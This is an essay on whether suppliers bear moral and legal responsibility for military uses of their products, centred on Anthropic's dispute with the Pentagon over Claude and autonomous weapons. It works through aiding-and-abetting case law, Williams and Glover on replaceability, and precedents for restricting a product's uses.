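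The firm's best reply is to ask what autonomy adds. If drones with an operator would stop nearly as many attacks, few people will die because the firm refuses to build the autonomous version, and the army is like a patient who can have the second-best drug. If enemy jamming makes drones with operators useless, many more will die. One commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* says that autonomous weapons give law-abiding democracies no legitimate advantage in battle, because human reflexes are already so good. This is hard to reconcile with the missile defenses on ships, which navies automated because people react too slowly.

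Some weapons are also easier than a vaccine for the buyer to misuse later. An army could turn a hunting drone on the villagers it once protected by changing the drone's orders, whereas a vaccine could help it attack them only indirectly, by keeping its soldiers healthy. A firm that trusts the army to defend the city but not to behave well later might therefore sell it the interceptor but not the hunting drone.

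Withholding a vaccine is usually, but not always, worse than withholding a weapon. This is because a vaccine prevents deaths without killing anyone, and a clinical trial can estimate in advance how many it will prevent, while a new weapon often replaces one that would have worked almost as well.

### What does a language model share with a vaccine?

A language model resembles a vaccine in that soldiers and civilians can both use it, and most of what it does for an army is harmless. But people rarely die for lack of a language model, and Anthropic was not the Pentagon's only supplier. A seller can also try to exclude one use of a model without affecting the rest, which is possible for a vaccine only in unusual cases, such as the CIA's use of a vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

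Some military uses of a model are much closer to medicine. Army surgeons might use one to decide whom to evacuate first, and planners might use one to check a list of targets against the locations of hospitals. If people came to depend on such systems, a developer that suddenly cut off the whole army could endanger them, as a drug company would endanger patients by stopping insulin deliveries. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have affected either use, at least while a person chose the targets. The government's decision to stop using Claude altogether affected far more such uses.

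Anthropic's refusal resembles that of a company that sells a sedative to army hospitals but won't allow its use on pilots before a mission, because nobody has shown that they can fly safely afterwards. Drug makers that keep their products out of executions also rule out a single use, though for a different reason. Unlike soldiers denied a vaccine they need, the wounded still get the sedative, and the army loses only one use of it. Whether that loss leads to deaths depends on how well the pilots would have flown after taking it.

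## How does the law separate ordinary supply from aiding a wrong?

Lawyers call helping in someone else's wrong "aiding and abetting." A supplier who does it can go to prison or, in a civil suit, have to pay the victims. Courts have judged several suppliers whose goods kept people healthy, as a vaccine does. A product's good uses have protected some sellers but not others, and courts disagree about what a seller must know or want to be an accomplice.

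### A pesticide and an ink chemical

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas, in Germany east of the Elbe. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case*, the firm disinfected public buildings, sent out technicians, and taught the army and the SS to use the gas. The gas was most valuable in wartime for killing lice, which spread typhus. But the SS also used it to murder people in concentration camps, above all at Auschwitz, which by early 1944 was receiving nearly two tons a month.

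In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying Zyklon B "well knowing" that the SS would kill prisoners with it. The prosecution did not have to show that they wanted anyone to die. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a material with "quite legitimate purposes" was no war crime, even if his client knew something about the killing. The judge advocate told the court's three officers to be sure of three facts: that Allied nationals had been killed with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to hang. It gave no reasons, but it must have rejected the argument that a pesticide's legitimate uses excuse a seller who knows it will be used to kill people.

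Most of the trial concerned what the men knew. A bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders, who complained that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic. According to this witness, Tesch proposed gassing Jews as one gasses vermin and offered to train the SS. The size of the gas orders was limited evidence of the men's knowledge. As Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out, killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the extra amount would hardly have shown in the accounts.

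Nobody produced direct evidence that Weinbacher knew, so the prosecution relied on his position. He ran the firm for about 200 days a year and had access to all its books. This is thin evidence for hanging a man, though a manager can't expect much sympathy if he says he never looked at an account he handled.

Drosihn went free. The judge advocate had said that if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, no knowledge of the killing could make him guilty. An engineer who builds a targeting system could not use this excuse so easily, because the army would be using his own work. (Tesch's lawyer also pleaded that the SS would have managed without his client. It did not save him.)

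The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold another product with an innocent use, shipping more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the 1980s. The chemical goes into inks and textile dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

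Under Dutch criminal law, intent includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that a crime will follow, so a seller can be guilty without being certain that the buyer will commit it. The courts found that van Anraat knew enough about the gas to share responsibility for the gassing, but they acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew the regime meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

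### Knowledge, direction and purpose

Neither man had to want the victims dead to be guilty. International judges have since argued about whether an accomplice's aims should matter, and have used three standards.

The Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague set out one standard for aiding a crime in its 1998 judgment against Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander. The helper must give practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and must know that it assists the crime, but need not share the criminal's purpose. This is close to the standard in Tesch's case and to Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity.

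In 2013 the tribunal's appeals judges added a requirement that the help be "specifically directed" at the crime. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre but also fought ordinary battles. The judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that he aimed his help at the crimes rather than at the war effort as a whole.

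Perišić's position resembles the open sale, in which a firm supplies an army with something useful for both its lawful and its wrongful acts. The added limit on liability lets off a supplier who knows about a massacre and sends more shells, provided that the army also has a front line to defend. Other judges soon rejected it. The Special Court for Sierra Leone did so in September 2013, when it upheld a fifty-year sentence against Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for helping rebels who murdered and mutilated civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals judges followed in January 2014. The requirements of knowledge and substantial effect already exclude most distant suppliers, so dropping the limit would not make every government that arms a brutal ally an accomplice to whatever the ally does. The limit mainly helps suppliers who know a great deal.

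The third standard is in the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, including by providing the means. In 2016 a trial chamber, ruling on a scheme to bribe witnesses, held that knowing one's conduct will help is not enough under this provision. A gas merchant who wants only to be paid might therefore not be liable under it. He may still be liable under Article 25(3)(d) if he intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

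The International Criminal Court can try executives but not companies, and the United States has not joined it. American suppliers have usually been more likely to face a civil suit at home than prosecution there.

### Products that anyone can buy

American judges often start from a case about morphine. Justice Elena Kagan retold it in a 2025 opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length. Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, supplied John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing narcotics illegally. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine.

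The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but the pharmacy kept giving Tate discounts on his largest morphine orders and pressing him to buy. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that a jury could convict the pharmacy because it had joined "both mind and hand" with him. Morphine is a legitimate medicine, but no honest practice could have explained Tate's orders.

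The Court's 2023 ruling on social media went the other way. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for the Islamic State, or ISIS, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) describes aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." To decide whether help was substantial, judges consider:

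- what kind of wrong the defendant assisted
- how much help it gave
- whether it was present
- its relation to the wrongdoer
- its state of mind
- how long the help lasted

The Court ruled unanimously against the family. ISIS had used the platforms as billions of other people did, without special treatment, and nobody alleged that it had used them to plan the attack. The Court compared creating a platform with creating email or cell phones, and found that communication providers have no duty to cut off customers who use their services for illicit ends. It also reasoned that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere.

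Kagan's 2025 opinion applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, claiming that they aided dealers who sold to traffickers. Kagan wrote that a merchant becomes an accomplice if he takes steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own." The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers responsible or give reason to think that the manufacturers had identified them. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers made military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, which the drug cartels wanted. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy them too.

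A case about medical supplies shows how a seller of useful goods can lose this protection. From about 2004, a militia called Jaysh al-Mahdi controlled Iraq's Ministry of Health and used it as a base for attacks on Americans. Victims and their families sued drug and equipment makers that had supplied the ministry, alleging that the companies paid bribes, typically 20 percent of a contract's price, and added free goods that the militia could sell on the black market. Some Americans in Iraq called the militia "The Pill Army" because it sometimes paid its fighters in drugs.

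Judge Pillard (2026), in *Joshua Atchley, et al. v. AstraZeneca UK Limited, et al*, held for the D.C. Circuit in January that the suit could proceed. Under the sliding scale she drew from the Twitter ruling, the looser the connection between the help and the attack, the more blameworthy the helper's conduct has to be. The companies allegedly dealt with the ministry in an unusual and corrupt way, and kept paying while the press reported where the money went. The victims did not need to trace a particular bribe to a particular attack. They have yet to prove their allegations, and the ruling does not treat selling medicine to a bad ministry as wrongful in itself.

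### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed liability further in a case that Sony and other music companies brought against Cox, an internet provider. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices that subscribers were pirating music, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* summarizes the new rule. A provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use.

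Cox had done neither. It had banned piracy in its contracts, sent warnings, suspended service and closed some accounts, as Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept other grounds for liability.

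The Cox test would have helped Tesch's defence. Zyklon B had a substantial lawful use, so the prosecution would have needed to show encouragement, and only the disputed report came close to showing that. The outcomes in Tesch and Cox are easier to reconcile if the gravity of the wrong matters, as the first factor in the Twitter case suggests. Cutting off a household's internet because somebody there copied songs may do more harm than the copying, but no comparable harm from stopping supply could have justified sending another shipment to Auschwitz.

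The last case concerned a product allegedly built for persecution. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco over its part in Golden Shield, a system for monitoring the internet in China. As Sotomayor recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), they alleged that Cisco marketed its technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, designed it to identify believers from their online activity, and kept upgrading it from California. They also alleged that the authorities used the information it collected to find and torture believers.

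If true, the allegations describe a clear case of tailoring. But in June the Court ended the claims without deciding whether Cisco had been complicit. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law. Eight agreed that a separate statute on torture does not cover those who only aid it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* says that the decision largely rules out such suits against companies over abuses by foreign governments.

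### Tailoring, knowledge and warnings

| Supplier | Product | Special treatment of the wrongdoer | Knowledge of the wrongdoer's acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Sales | Morphine | Discounts, sales pressure | One doctor's impossible orders, after an official warning | Guilty |
| Tesch | Pesticide | Disputed evidence of advice on killing | Use of the gas for murder | Guilty |
| Van Anraat | Ink chemical | Not needed for guilt | Use in mustard gas | Guilty |
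| Twitter and others | Social media | None alleged | General use by ISIS | Suit dismissed |
| Gun makers | Firearms | None shown | Some dealers, not identified | Suit dismissed |
| Drug and equipment makers | Medical goods | Alleged bribes and free goods | Alleged awareness of attacks | Suit may proceed |
| Cox | Internet access | None | Notices about particular accounts | Not liable |
| Cisco | Surveillance system | Alleged custom design | Alleged awareness of persecution | No right to sue |

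Adapting a product to a crime is strong evidence against a supplier because it is hard to do by accident. But suppliers of standard goods can also be guilty, as Tesch and van Anraat were. Their guilt depended on knowing what a particular buyer was doing, whereas the gun makers knew only that some buyers were breaking the law.

Warnings matter mainly because a supplier who has received them can't claim ignorance. They count for more against a supplier that responds by selling harder, as the pharmacy did, than against one that responds by warning its customers, as Cox did. Cox is an extreme case because it received notices about particular accounts and still escaped liability.

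The firm that builds the targeting system has tailored its product to attacks, but an army can attack lawfully, so a court would need evidence that the firm knew of unlawful attacks and helped with them. If the army's commander told the firm he wanted drones to shoot everyone in a certain village, and the firm adjusted the software to do that, it would be an accomplice under the knowledge standard and very probably under the stricter ones too.

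The firm in the open sale is less like Twitter than it first appears, because an army isn't one anonymous subscriber among billions. A firm that sells to a defense ministry knows its customer's name, negotiates a contract and may send engineers to help install the product. The developer of a special version such as Claude Gov could not easily call its dealings with the buyer passive and indifferent. Still, a model customized for intelligence analysts is not tailored to a war crime, just as forms printed for an army are not. The firm starts to risk liability if it learns that officers are using the model to pick unlawful targets and helps them do it faster.

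The vaccine maker would not be liable under nearly any of these standards, because giving soldiers the same treatment as anyone else rarely has a substantial effect on a specific crime. A firm that knowingly vaccinated troops who planned to spread the disease would be an exception, in a position much like Tesch's.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Companies should respond to some harms even when no court could require them to. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe how. They create no new legal obligations, but they cover harm by a company's customers, including governments.

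The principles distinguish three degrees of company involvement in a harm, and a guide published by the UN human rights office in 2012 gives examples of each. A restaurant that turns people away because of their race causes a harm. An internet company that gives user data to a government hunting dissidents contributes to one. A clothing brand is merely linked to a harm when its supplier breaches its contract by passing embroidery on to children working at home.

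A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help repair the damage. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over the party responsible, and try to gain more if it has too little. If this fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after taking into account the harm to human rights that leaving might do. A vaccine maker could therefore follow the principles by staying, since its departure would leave patients without protection.

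John Ruggie, the Harvard scholar who drafted the principles, explained in 2017 that contributing to harm and being linked to it lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how good its preventive measures were. The firm in the open sale might begin as merely linked to an unlawful strike. If it learns that headquarters uses its model to choose such targets, does nothing and renews the contract, it has probably begun to contribute. In the restricted sale, the firm tries to stay closer to being merely linked.

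This fits suppliers better than a choice between guilt and innocence, because a firm's involvement can grow while its product stays the same. It gives less guidance when the customer is an army. A clothing brand can threaten to take its orders elsewhere, but a software vendor may have little influence over a defense ministry, which can replace the vendor or, as Anthropic found, punish it.

### Lawful suppliers who are still to blame

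A company can win in court without showing that it behaved well. Cisco won because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and it would have won even if every allegation were true. The gun makers won partly because of a statute Congress passed to stop suits over criminals' misuse of firearms.

Courts also have reasons not to impose liability for some blameworthy conduct. Holding an internet provider liable for its customers' crimes may lead it to disconnect innocent people, and a large damages award can be out of proportion to a small fault. Kagan acknowledged that failures to act rarely amount to aiding and abetting "even if in some sense blameworthy." Suppose a manager at a social media company sees an ISIS recruiting video and leaves it up because he wants to go to lunch. Under the Twitter ruling, this would not make the company an accomplice to the next attack, but the manager has still behaved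 badly.

Autonomous weapons widen this gap, because a supplier can be an accomplice only if there is a crime. War crimes generally require someone to intend the unlawful killing or at least to be reckless about it. If a drone mistakes a wedding for a convoy and its commander had good reason to trust it, there may be no crime. The responsibility gap that worries Sparrow would then extend to the supplier as well as the commander. But a firm that expected such mistakes and sold the drone anyway would still have contributed to the deaths, and the lack of a guilty commander would not excuse it.

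The law is least helpful to someone who accepts the dignity argument, because no court would convict anyone for supplying a machine that kills only lawful targets.

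## Does refusing matter if someone else will supply?

Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have managed without his client. The court was not persuaded, but a firm deciding whether to supply an army may find the argument harder to dismiss. If a rival will deliver the same product next month, refusing may save nobody. Two philosophers examined this problem of replaceability in the 1970s, and both used the example of a scientist offered work on chemical weapons.

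### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, an abridged version for students, describes the case. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is damaging the children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

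Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. A firm could similarly argue that if the army will get a targeting system anyway, it should come from a firm that tests its work.

This argument for staying involved depends on having some control over the work, as George does because he can decide how hard he works. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov, so accepting the "all lawful uses" clause would have given it little influence over how the Pentagon used the model, apart from whatever Claude's training made it decline.

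Working slowly on purpose also has drawbacks. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job and does just enough to avoid being fired. He has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the habit out of the rest of his life. A firm that signed the Pentagon's clause and then deliberately worked slowly would have the same problem, and it would be doing much of what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

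### When refusals add up

Glover's other main example is the excuse that Britain might as well sell arms to South Africa because another country would. He notes that if this excuse works for an arms dealer, it also seems to work for a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs. Few of us would accept it from a torturer, but it is hard to refute if only consequences count. Kagan (2011) also suggests that consequentialists may find such cases troubling by their own standards.

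The excuse that one person's contribution makes no difference sometimes ignores how small harms add up. In Glover's story, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return, feeling some guilt, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the bowls are empty again. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each person who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

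This answers a firm whose software makes an army's wrongful strikes slightly faster, along with the software of ninety-nine other firms. It doesn't answer the firm in the targeting system case, because an army needs only one company to build the system. That is more like an election, where a single vote either decides the result or changes nothing. Suppose that five firms could build the system and each of the others would refuse with probability *q*, independently of the rest. Then:

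> Chance that my refusal stops the system = *q* × *q* × *q* × *q*

If *q* is 0.5, the chance is about 6 percent. For a weapon that would wrongly kill a thousand people, refusing would then save about 62 lives on average, which is a strong reason to refuse. If *q* is 0.1, the chance is one in ten thousand, and refusing would save a tenth of a life on average. A refusal therefore has almost no expected effect unless other firms are reasonably likely to refuse too.

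The assumption that firms decide independently is unrealistic, because they watch each other. Glover calls the result a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If my refusal emboldens the other four enough to raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of stopping the system doubles to 13 percent. If a rival's acceptance makes the rest feel foolish for holding out, that chance falls.

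Fairness gives a firm another reason to join others in refusing. When one man stops pushing a stalled car, the others have to push harder, and Glover thinks they can fairly complain. Similarly, a firm that accepts terms its competitor has refused makes refusing more expensive for the competitor. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) adds that leaving the work to others might be unfair even if it doesn't add to their burden. But fairness doesn't give this reason to a lone firm whose rivals have already accepted the terms.

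That firm can still hope to influence people by example. Glover says a scientist who turns down the weapons job on principle makes the work a little less respectable and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas a disappointed applicant will only grumble about the job market. Glover admits an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do better to take the job. Williams likewise thinks George is too little known for his example to matter. A company whose refusal makes the news around the world has a better chance of influencing others.

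### George's integrity

Williams thinks George should refuse even if nobody hears about it. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If George refuses and the other chemist develops a new gas, that is the other chemist's doing, and George only left him the opportunity. Opposing such weapons may also be a commitment on which George has built his life. Williams finds it absurd to expect George to give up that commitment whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation, and calls this demand "an attack on his integrity."

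Williams doesn't think integrity always justifies refusing. In his companion case, a traveler named Jim can save nineteen prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams supposes that Jim probably should. If Jim refuses, he fails to save nineteen people who are standing in front of him.

Glover replies that people who avoid doing wrong themselves usually leave somebody else to suffer the consequences. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel lowers an onion she once gave to a beggar and starts to pull her out with it. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover admires people who can't bring themselves to kill, but he thinks an admirable character sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

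The integrity argument is weaker for companies than for people, because a company hasn't built a life around anything, though its engineers may have. An engineer who would resign rather than write targeting code has George's reason to refuse in full. Her employer can cite that reason on her behalf, but a company can't make this argument if its staff don't mind the work.

Amodei's reason holds up better against the objection that someone else will supply. An engineer who won't certify a weak bridge shouldn't sign just because a careless colleague will, since her certification would still be false. If selling Claude for fully autonomous weapons implied that it was fit for them, Amodei had a reason to refuse that didn't depend on what OpenAI would do. The Pentagon could reply that it wanted permission to use Claude, not assurance that it was fit, and that Anthropic could have sold the model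 with a warning. That seems fair, but a warning protects civilians only if the buyer heeds it.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest. In 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

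Other contractors, above all Palantir, took over the work. Maven grew into a system that the military uses to analyze intelligence, and by 2026 it was running on Claude. Google gave up its pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives said there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Their argument is a version of the older chemist's, with countries in place of job applicants.

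Google's refusal may have slowed Maven for a while but did not stop it. It still achieved something for people who shared George's objection, because Google's engineers did not have to do this work for several years. It was less successful as an example to others. Google's later return may have done more to make military work respectable than its departure did to discredit it, since people take more notice when a well-known objector changes position.

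### The Pentagon after Claude

In June, more than three months into the six-month phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on August 31.

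On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months before (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By October 5, about a month after the six months ran out, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

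Replacing Claude was therefore slow, but the Pentagon spent those months moving intelligence analysis and other work that Anthropic had never objected to. An opponent of autonomous weapons would want the weapons themselves delayed, and it is unknown whether the refusal delayed a fully autonomous weapon at all.

The Pentagon doesn't admit to having lost much by replacing Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he was unlikely to tell reporters that the switch was a mistake. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, and not the models that replaced Claude.

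Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses, but its rivals accepted it, whatever else their contracts say. The refusal also drew new competitors into the market. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that small defense AI companies were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. A commenter on the forum thread *Department of War* recalled a friend defending Anthropic for "leading from the front," by which the friend meant that it could build the most advanced models while setting an ethical example. The commenter now doubted this, because rivals can race to catch up without copying the ethics, and cited OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

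This evidence doesn't rule out that the example had some effect. OpenAI and Google might have accepted looser terms if nobody had objected. It is also early to judge, since Google's pledge lasted almost seven years and Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old.

Government policy has not moved toward Anthropic's position either. In September, Michael still wanted software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way," and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Trump ordered a rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive in June, and the new version could be more permissive. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, perhaps helped by the publicity, but a committee vote doesn't bind the Pentagon.

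The clearest change is in how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, and that the priority was now to have several. This is sensible purchasing, and it will also make the next company to refuse easier to replace. So far, Anthropic's refusal has mainly changed who supplies the Pentagon.

### If refusing does little good, it also does little harm

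In his announcement of February 27, reproduced on the *Department of War* thread, Hegseth said that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh the lives of American troops, and he promised a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service." These claims are hard to reconcile. The refusal could have endangered many troops only if Anthropic was hard to replace, and in that case refusing made a real difference. Hegseth could reply that the danger was a supplier objecting in the middle of an operation, when it would be too late to switch. That is a reason to choose suppliers carefully before a war, but it doesn't show that troops suffer when one of several suppliers declines in advance.

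Anthropic's defenders likewise can't consistently give the company much credit for keeping AI out of autonomous weapons while saying that the army lost nothing because it could buy a similar model from OpenAI.

Let *r* be the chance that another firm supplies something just as good, just as quickly. Refusing then prevents only (1 − *r*) of the harm the product would have done, and loses only (1 − *r*) of the good. Suppose a targeting system would wrongly kill a hundred people and a vaccine would save a hundred. If *r* is 0.9 for both, then on average refusing the targeting system spares ten people and refusing the vaccine leads to ten deaths. Refusing the vaccine is still worse, but it is much less bad than if the firm had the only doses.

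In the open sale, *r* is close to 1 because several companies sell good language models, so refusing does little good and little harm. Reasons that don't depend on *r*, such as George's integrity or an engineer's honesty about her product, then matter more. Glover's complaint about clean hands is also much weaker here, because refusing makes hardly anybody worse off if the army has a similar model within weeks.

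The exception is George's situation, where the replacement is worse. If a careless firm takes over the targeting system, refusing could lead to deaths that a careful firm would have prevented, just as patients suffer if the only other vaccine is a poor one. A firm that expects this has a real reason to stay, but it should be wary of that expectation, because nearly every supplier believes it is more careful than its rivals.

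## Can a developer supply a general-purpose product and refuse one use of it?

A firm that keeps selling to the army because its replacement might be careless still has to decide which uses to allow. It could make a restricted sale, offering its language model for every use except fully autonomous weapons. Suppliers of drugs, satellite links and cloud storage have tried similar arrangements, with mixed results.

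### How a supplier restricts a use

A supplier usually starts with the contract, by having the buyer promise not to use the product for a particular purpose. Such a promise is easy to write but does not by itself prevent that use. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees with the government typically has to keep working and seek compensation later. Anthropic's 2025 award was a looser kind of agreement called an "other transaction," which gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated.

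The supplier can also control distribution by choosing who may buy or resell the product. This is hard when it reaches users as part of another company's product. Claude ran on classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven system, and Tillipman points out that a developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how the military uses a model it obtains through another company.

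Technical safeguards can prevent a forbidden use, not just make it a breach of the terms. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The Internet Governance Project calls such controls crude because they miss the context. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens hinders a public health agency as well as a poisoner.

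A supplier can monitor whether the buyer is keeping its promise, for example by reading usage logs or having staff work alongside the buyer's. Both are difficult when the work is secret.

Finally, the supplier can cut off service. By then the forbidden use has happened, and the buyer loses the harmless uses too. A supplier may also be unable to cut off an army. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

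### Anesthetics and executions

In 2011 several American states began executing prisoners with pentobarbital, a sedative that hospitals use to treat severe epileptic seizures. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, wrote to the states asking them to stop, but the states continued. The company considered withdrawing the drug but decided that patients needed it. From July 2011 it sold pentobarbital only through a distributor that checked each order and refused prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Other buyers had to promise in writing not to resell the drug without permission or make it available for executions.

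Pfizer announced similar controls in May 2016 for seven drugs, including the anesthetic propofol. Government buyers had to certify that they wanted the drugs for patients. By then, more than twenty American and European companies had taken such steps, and states could no longer buy approved execution drugs on the open market.

Hospitals kept their supplies, but executions did not stop. Texas and other states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and many states made their suppliers' names secret. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The United States executed 43 people in 2011, 20 in 2016 and more than 40 in 2025. The controls had a clearer effect in Ohio, where Governor Mike DeWine has postponed executions since 2019. He feared that a company whose drugs the state used to kill prisoners might stop selling the state medicines for anyone else.

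Some buyers also got around the controls. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of buying a Pfizer muscle relaxant without disclosing that it was for executions. McKesson refunded the money and asked for the drug back, but the state kept it and executed four men that April.

Lundbeck and Pfizer could limit the use of their drugs in executions by having distributors refuse prisons and supply hospitals, because the two are mostly separate buyers. An AI developer that supplies an army can't separate uses this way, because the army is a single buyer and the same officer can use a model both to translate documents and to rank targets.

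### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Ukrainian troops used the service to talk to each other, fly drones and correct artillery fire. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

In the best-known refusal, in September 2022, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, turned down Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage near Crimea, which it wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He later wrote that agreeing would have made the company "explicitly complicit in a major act of war." Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched the coverage off, but later corrected this because it had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink shut down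 over parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian advance, but SpaceX disputed this.

Ukraine continued to attack the fleet by other means and to use Starlink for military traffic. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which made the Ukrainian army's connection less dependent on Elon Musk's judgment.

SpaceX could restrict Starlink by place because it controls where its satellites provide service. But a user's location is a poor guide to whether the use is moral. People near Crimea could have used a connection to guide an attack or to call an ambulance, and refusing coverage there ruled out both. The episode also shows why armies dislike suppliers who can control a product while it is in use. Whatever one thinks of Musk's reasons, Ukrainian officers had to plan an attack around what a businessman in another country would allow.

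### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. The ministry kept other services, including protection against cyberattacks.

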